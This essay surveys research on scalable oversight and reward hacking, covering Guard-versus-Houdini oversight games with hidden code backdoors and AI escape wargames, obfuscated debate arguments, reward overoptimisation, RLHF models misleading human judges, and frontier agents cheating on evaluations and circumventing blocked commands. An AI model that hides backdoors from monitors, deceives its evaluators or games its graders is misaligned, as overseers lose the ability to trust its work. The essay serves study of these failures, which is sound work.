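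In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games between an overseer, the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, the Houdini. They paired models in both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, or about a 91% chance. They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured roughly by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

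General ability helped the Houdini and Guard roles by different amounts. In a backdoor game, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard reviews the code. As general ability rose, models improved much faster as Houdinis than as Guards. In a debate game, where two Houdinis argue and the Guard judges, only the Guard improved. So two components from the same model can differ in strength at the tasks a scheme gives them, which is Garrabrant's point about asymmetric games.

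The backdoor result is less alarming than it sounds. More capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked and passed the program's ordinary tests, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weaker models. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens when people split oversight into stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to skill in either role. The first Guard is 800 points below the final model in general ability. With a single stage, oversight has a 9% chance of success. With two stages, the chance is 50% at each stage and 25% overall. With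 four, it is 76% at each stage and about 33% overall. A fifth stage lowers the overall chance slightly, because every stage is another opportunity to fail.

For the four real games, they used the fitted ratings to estimate the chance of success with the best number of stages. These are the estimates for a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
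|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is hardly more encouraging than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

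These numbers are poor forecasts of how often real oversight would fail. Engels and colleagues simulated only single stages and calculated the rest, assuming that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old, and they acted deceptively because their instructions told them to. In the wargame, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, so a good story could count as a successful escape. The study provides better evidence for a different claim, that the balance between overseer and overseen depends heavily on the task.

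### Attackers and defenders with more computing power

A suggester that searches for plans its verifier will wrongly accept resembles a hacker searching for text to fool a filter. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how that contest changes with model size and computing power. It tested two families of models, with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string to a message, and the stronger versions repeatedly adjusted the string until the model changed its answer.

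Without special training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

The defence was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model and adds the attack strings, successful or not, to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

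Howe and colleagues then asked how much more computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time against a spam filter as the defender uses more. At every model size they studied, the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew as the square root, for example, the attacker would need only ten times as much when the defender used a hundred times as much. The actual rate varied with model size. Attacks also took more computation on larger models, so if that trend continues, the defender could eventually gain the advantage.

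A verifier may face attacks that its training didn't cover. Adversarial training on strings at the end of a message gave the larger models good protection against strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Howe and colleagues mainly tested one defence, and developers combine several, so attackers may find real systems harder to attack. Still, a scheme that needs its verifier to keep pace with its suggester can't count on equal increases in computing power being enough.

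### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate between two AIs appears to deal with relative scale by making the opponents equally strong. One gives an answer, the other challenges it, and a person judges. The AIs break the argument into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. If each claim rests on two others and the argument is 30 levels deep, it has about a billion claims at the bottom, but a debate can follow a single path through it.

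The original analysis of debate assumed debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater would always know which line of argument led to the false claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the method with human debaters and judges, whose abilities are limited. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which both sides know is wrong but whose mistake neither can find.

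Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to reliably pick the false one, and to do so again each time the opponent divides a range in two.

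The honest debater could present the primality test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater would reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, but that nobody can tell where. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, every step of the honest one will be correct, and so will almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop trusting arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. The method for building these dishonest arguments was fairly general. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true and would support the answer if true. After doing this many times, the debater has probably assumed several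 false claims without knowing which.

Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two that the researchers partly wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. A judge who is 99% reliable on each of 30 independent claims has only a 74% chance of getting them all right, so debate also suffers when its human judge is weaker than the scheme assumes.

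Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing resources, people can essentially trust only conclusions that those resources would be enough to verify. A judge could check a small argument, or one so robust that it stays correct unless it has many flaws, but many important decisions don't come with either kind. Barnes and Christiano therefore became interested in trusting what models learn from data, an approach related to imitative generalisation.

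### What prover–estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. Human judgement settles the last round.

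The prover earns its reward by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 60% chance, but its later probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. The prover gains in proportion to the 30-point difference if it said 60% was too low, and loses the same amount if it said 60% was too high.

This removes the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator can rate the overall argument as wrong while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the estimator does the same in the next round, its error shrinks to about one point. The prover can't find a large error to exploit, so it earns little.

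The same tactic could defeat an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator can express a little doubt about everything. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Here *ρ* is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study adds up to at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. For an argument that needs all of its hundred steps to be correct, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

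Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if it can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is stable.
- For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable and full of obfuscation. This estimator needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power.

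Without stability, then, the method may reject a correct argument, but it still doesn't reward a false one. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

The assumption about relative computing power is milder than the original one, but it can still be hard to meet. The required size of the estimator includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only with a few subclaims per round. The estimator also has to respond to a particular prover. If training improves the prover and the estimator falls behind, the guarantee no longer applies.

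The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to build it. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that does as well.

A further result shows that the prover will answer a fraction of more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly if training reaches a suitable equilibrium. The result also requires that the debaters can answer the subclaims, and that the arguments are stable, on all but a tiny share of questions. With *ρ* at 4 and a depth of five, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers means each condition may fail on only about one question in 410,000.

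Mathematical proofs are a poor fit for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate method, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The method also doesn't yet handle systematic mistakes by the human judge, or debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims.

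### Passing one criterion and failing another

Three examples show that a scheme can pass any one of the three criteria and fail either of the others. The first has one learned predictor and a fixed rule for choosing actions that people would approve of. The second is the learner that plays a video game for its score. The third pairs a suggester with a verifier that rejects every plan it can't follow.

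| Scheme | Scaling up | Scaling down | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on predicted approval | Passes, if people would approve only of good actions | Fails, because the predicted people may approve of bad actions | Passes, because it has only one learned component |
| Play a video game for its score | Fails, because a strong learner exploits a glitch | Passes, because a weak learner just plays badly | Passes, because it has only one learned component |
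| Suggest plans and verify them | Passes, because a perfect verifier catches every flaw | Passes, because two weak components get little done | Fails, because a much stronger suggester can write flawed plans that the verifier thinks it follows |

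## Have real systems failed in these ways as they became more capable?

Researchers can check the reasoning behind the test without building a perfect predictor. If a scheme is safe only because one of its components is weak, strengthening that component should make the outcome worse by the designers' standards, even as the measured score rises. This failure is usually reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

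The prediction assumes that everything else in the scheme stays the same. Researchers can ensure this in small experiments, but mostly can't when they compare commercial models, because developers change the training as well as the model.

### Stronger agents, same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward that the agents never trained on. Then they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

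In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the agent for a proxy, high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Large ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The much more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

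As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. In most of the cases they checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, although average speed in the merging example was an exception.

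Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Agents that could control their cars more finely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. On one Atari proxy, a larger network did not reduce the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

One of the five failures is debatable. Larger networks better protected the diabetic patient from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, though a doctor might well have counted it as a success.

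In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always fail as networks get larger, at least over the range of sizes tested.

### Searching harder against a learned judge

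Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand, whereas chatbot developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a system can optimise against such a model before the results get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and used the gold model to score those answers.

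They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model that writes the answers, known as the policy. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from their starting values. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted these curves:

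- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation worsens them. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly with *n*. If the peak came at 100 answers, picking the best of about 5 million would be no better than taking the first answer, and searching further would be worse. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

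Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, though that increase raised the divergence only from about 6 to about 10.

The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

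### Does a stronger judge help?

Gao and colleagues also found evidence that scaling up can help. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, which in the best-of-*n* formula means that, for a fixed *α*, the score peaks higher and starts to decline later. Halving *β* doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

Larger policies didn't clearly make overoptimisation worse, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

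This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Pan and colleagues' result, because the two experiments held different things fixed. Pan and colleagues let each agent get as much proxy reward as it could, and bigger agents could get more. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from their starting points, where bigger policies didn't optimise any harder against the reward model. Garrabrant's check is about how hard a system optimises, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that.

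A larger reward model isn't reliably a better judge either. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, could tell a good answer from one built to exploit reward models. On average, they scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than models of 3 and 8 billion on most kinds of exploit. The models differ in maker and training data, so, unlike Gao and colleagues' work, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a developer who only switches to a larger reward model may not get a more robust one.

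The amount of data used to train the judge also limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the achievable gain very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. A developer who keeps optimising harder without collecting far more data soon stops making gains and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

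Improving the reward and enlarging the model may work best together. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cruder reward still pointed in the wrong direction on average with a 32-billion-parameter model. When the reward took the correct answer into account, a model of the same size had the lowest hacking rate in the study, 11.9%. Hoogland's *The Sweet Lesson* offers deliberative alignment as another candidate for a safeguard that improves with scale. The model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, and giving it more computing power to do so makes it safer. Hoogland leaves open whether such a model has absorbed the rules or only learned shallow rules of thumb, and only the first would be reassuring in the limit.

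### When the judge is a person in a hurry

Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits any mismatch between what people label as good and what they actually want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this mismatch with human judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

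They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model against a reward model, trying both a general and a task-specific version. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Their pay depended on judging correctly.

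| | Rise in approval after RLHF (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were little or no more correct. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

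Deception seems to be harder to detect when nobody has asked for it, as was the case here. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal workings and had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on these models.

This experiment varies the amount of training, not the size of the model, so it isn't evidence that bigger models mislead people more. But it does show the party-planning failure in a real system. People with hours to spend on each answer would presumably have done better, but developers can't give every answer that much attention.

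### Cheating in frontier models

By 2025 the leading commercial models were exploiting flaws in their scoring without any special set-up. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and correctly said that users wouldn't want it, so the exploits didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

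Telling models not to reward hack helped surprisingly little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from MIRI, reproduces METR's figures from one test. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

When developers block shortcuts, agents also tend to find new ones. According to Rogero, agents that couldn't find leaked answers on the web went to a test's source code, and when Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands for reaching it, their agents tried others. This resembles the failure Garrabrant described, in which an AI finds a way around its restrictions. OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were trying to get past an evaluation, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s (2026) account of the METR investigation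 by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

Some of this may come from models learning to care about the grader. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained copies of o3, an OpenAI model, to believe that users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. The copies strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew during o3's original training, as a critic of the reward button would have predicted.

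Cheating can also hide how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. OpenAI's system card, quoted by R&D World, also reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with enormous uncertainty) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement. Uncertainty this large makes it harder to ensure that an alignment scheme is used only at capability levels where it is safe.

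### Do more capable models cheat more often?

The clearest increase in these failures comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain ran models on real software bugs that had already been fixed. In the standard setting, a model can look up the fix on the web or in the project's history. Jain then blocked access to both and ran the models again.

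| Model, at its highest effort setting | Standard | Sealed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by almost 15 points but the sealed score rose by only 6. The gap between the two scores did not grow in this way from one version of OpenAI's models to the next. Within a single version, though, the gap tended to widen at higher effort settings. For GPT-5.5, it went from 1.1 points at medium effort to 2.6 and then 3.4 as effort increased. These comparisons are closer to a fair test of scaling up, because only the effort setting changes. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, and the gap for Opus 4.6 shrank slightly.

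*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents wrote software against tests they could see, and the researchers then ran hidden tests of the same requirements. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though it never reached zero.

The two results may not conflict. In *SpecBench*, the hack is a brittle program that handles the visible tests and little else, which a weak programmer would produce anyway. In Jain's test, the hack takes some resourcefulness, such as realising that a bug is old enough for somebody to have fixed it. More skill should make the first kind of hack rarer and the second kind more common. The omnipotence test is mainly about the second kind, because a system that optimises only for the score would still have reason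 to use such hacks however skilled it became.

Other evidence is just as mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to break the rules in cybersecurity evaluations, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks cheating depends a good deal on the details of training, as well as on capability. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, the more capable Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5% respectively.

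A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 barely gained from the open setting in Jain's test, but by METR's count it tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another programming benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that for most models, cheating becomes more common as tasks get harder. Evaluators give stronger models harder tasks, which might explain part of a rise in cheating from year to year.

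Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero isolates the effect of training better than most comparisons do, because the two share a base model but R1-Zero had extra reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models. It declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models, which seems right. The better-controlled evidence mostly links these failures to how strongly training optimises a flawed score.

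### From a curve to a limit

These experiments show that real systems, and not only impossible machines, can fail in the ways the test identifies. Ordinary agents stopped their cars on the slip road, and 7-billion-parameter models misled their judges. The experiments don't show what happens at the optimum, because none of the curves measured so far extends close to it.

Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-*n* experiment reached a KL divergence of 10 from the original policy, far less than full optimisation could require. Suppose the answer with the highest possible proxy score is 500 words long, and the original policy would give each of those words a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence of 500 × log 1,000, or about 3,450. Their formulas also can't hold indefinitely, because they predict that the gold score falls without limit, but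 answers of bounded length have a lowest possible gold score.

Favourable trends are no safer to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues found that *β* falls roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. If that trend continued, *β* would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimisation would vanish, but results from reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters don't justify believing that. They also warned that the curves might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do this, but the models of 2026 do reason about how to get past a grader.

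A trend can also change abruptly within the range that matters. A team that had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen good merging and no sign of trouble. As in the calculation about searching for corrupting plans, a system that will later find the exploit can look exactly like one that never will. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compare a new agent with a trusted one, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

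A falling rate of cheating may not mean that models are safer. The harm also depends on what a successful hack does, so AISI expects the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant. Evaluators also count only the cheating they detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid getting caught.

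## Must a scheme work at every scale, or only far enough?

The test judges a scheme under conditions that no real system will face. Some critics think the tester imagines the wrong kind of agent. Others accept the agent but would scale it up only so far when testing a scheme.

### Agents that don't look for their own errors

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner (2022) rejects the idea that a scheme needs a robust grader. A grader is whatever scores the AI's plans, such as a reward model or a simulated person, and a robust one never gives a top score to a bad plan. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

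He agrees that a clever AI could exploit real graders. He is 95% confident that any such grader would give high scores to some inputs that have nothing to do with what its designers wanted. But only an agent that cares about the score has a reason to look for those inputs.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him care about her opinion of how hard he works, or about working hard. If he cares about her opinion and is clever enough, he will look for anything that improves it, including ways to fool her, so she would have to judge correctly every plan he could think of. If he cares about working hard, fooling her gains him nothing.

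Turner thinks of values as many learned influences on decisions rather than a formula that the mind maximises. A person who likes candy may have thousands of these influences. One makes her reach for candy when she sees it, another makes her plan a trip to get some when she is hungry, and a third makes her salivate when she hears the word. If she lost the third, she would still like candy. She also doesn't search for whatever sight or thought would set off these influences most strongly, because she wants candy and that search would probably turn up some bizarre stimulus instead.

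If an AI has values of this kind, Garrabrant's check has nothing to work on, because the AI isn't maximising a score.

A more capable AI considers more plans, so it might still come across one it badly overrates. Turner answers that a capable agent also chooses what to think about. Suppose an AI wants to make diamonds, and one possible plan involves simulating a hostile superintelligence in detail. The AI can foresee that the simulated mind might trick it into making fewer diamonds, so it doesn't run the simulation. It will still make mistakes, but it has no reason to look for plans that would lead to them.

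One version of the diamond problem tries to make the problem easier by giving the AI unlimited computing power and leaving out its ability to reflect on its own thinking. Turner suspects that these assumptions make it unsolvable, because the AI then has to score every possible plan and can't decide to skip any. If so, a scheme could fail the test just because the tester replaced a reflective planner with an exhaustive one.

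### Something still selects the plans

Steven Byrnes thought that Turner had only hidden the conflict. A programmer who wants diamonds may train an AI that wants diamonds too, but its idea of a diamond may differ slightly from the programmer's. When the AI finds a brilliant new way to make what it calls diamonds, the programmer sees it exploiting a loophole. Byrnes also pointed out that a grader can tolerate small flaws as well as a liking for candy can. If a grader compares each plan with a billion graded examples, losing a few would hardly matter.

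After they talked, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing. He objected to agents whose main or only aim is a high score, but not to agents that score plans the way people do when they pick the most enjoyable of five ideas for an afternoon.

Rohin Shah's reply applies however the AI works internally. A useful AI has to come up with plans that work, and very few possible plans do, so something must select very strongly for them. If that something differs slightly from what people want, the selected plans may be bad. Shah imagines a child who values challenging work, which is close to the value his mother intended but not the same. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for them, and end up with an AI that makes pictures. Considering only two or three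 plans wouldn't make an AI safe, because something had to generate those few out of all the possible ones.

Turner thought the two risks were very different in size, because a single badly overrated plan can ruin a scheme that searches for high scores, whereas somewhat imperfect values can still lead to good results. Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only robust enough that the agent using it can't exploit its remaining errors. Shah was defending graders, but his answer also supports a bounded standard, because "robust enough" depends on how capable the agent is.

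Values like these might also change. One commenter thought Turner had described immature minds. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where he studies alone and his grandmother keeps bringing him cake. His habits no longer fit, but he can notice that they all served hard work, adopt that as an explicit goal and plan for it. An AI that did this might adopt a goal its trainers never intended. Turner himself expects some small changes in the strength of an AI's values to cause sudden large changes in its behaviour, which he considers a key source of danger.

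Turner's objection doesn't apply to the reward button or the party-planning assistant, since both search for the highest score by design. That search works against the designers, which is the case where Shlegeris thought worst-case assumptions were justified. For other schemes, the objection means designers would have to show that training produces decent values and not a desire for high scores. The copies of o3 that favoured the grader over the user are some evidence against that.

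### As intelligent as physics allows

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, doesn't think a scheme has to work at every scale. He would consider the problem solved if people avoid a takeover by misaligned AIs and get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, at least partly from superintelligent agents. They needn't be confident that the same techniques would work on an AI as intelligent as physics allows. He once pictured a solution as a way to build AIs that people would gladly give unlimited power, or whose values they would gladly see pursued without limit, but he now thinks this is the wrong standard.

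Carlsmith also counts the AI's surroundings as part of the solution, whereas Yudkowsky's omnipotence test deliberately ignores them. Whether an AI tries to seize power depends on its motives, its other options and its chance of success, which other AIs and human institutions might keep low. Carlsmith accepts, though, that perhaps only another superintelligent AI could hold a superintelligent AI in check, in which case people would depend on the motives of these AIs as a group.

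This standard is lower than perfection but still far beyond what developers can test. A scheme would have to hold for agents much more capable than any person, and the first serious failure might be a takeover. An idealised predictor therefore remains useful as a rough stand-in for such an agent. But a scheme that breaks only with an infinite search does not necessarily fail this standard, so the tester has to estimate how large a search would break it.

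### Handing the problem over

The requirement could be even weaker if AIs helped to do the research, because a scheme would then have to last only until trustworthy AIs could replace it with a better one. Carlsmith focuses on an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

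Carlsmith argues that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. Building an MVP first might also work where people alone would fail. People could still check the AIs' work and step in when they find a problem.

The first scheme would then have to withstand planners and predictors about as good as top human researchers, a far weaker requirement than withstanding perfect ones. Christiano's definition of scalability ruled out relying on future researchers' insights, whereas Carlsmith relies on them and expects AIs to supply many of them.

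*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. Researchers start with an agent that isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The agent helps them align its successor and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the successor, which helps with the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. The researchers hope that each step is small enough for the current agent to handle.

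No single scheme in this chain has to work at every scale, but the method for judging each new agent has to keep working all the way up the chain. Errors also accumulate. If each judgement had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps would be about 18%.

Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of making this work, but lists many ways it could fail. The AIs might sabotage their research or hold back their best work. Developers might get capable and honest AI researchers but give them too little time or computing power. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. He is most hopeful about research that can be checked by experiments or formal proofs, and less hopeful about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking it over.

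### What automated researchers did in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had teams of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to two days reading the literature, inventing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. A separate program scored the results.

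For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

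Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to a link in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability and an audit can measure the faults. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits this result better.

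The experiments didn't show whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, 26 times by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

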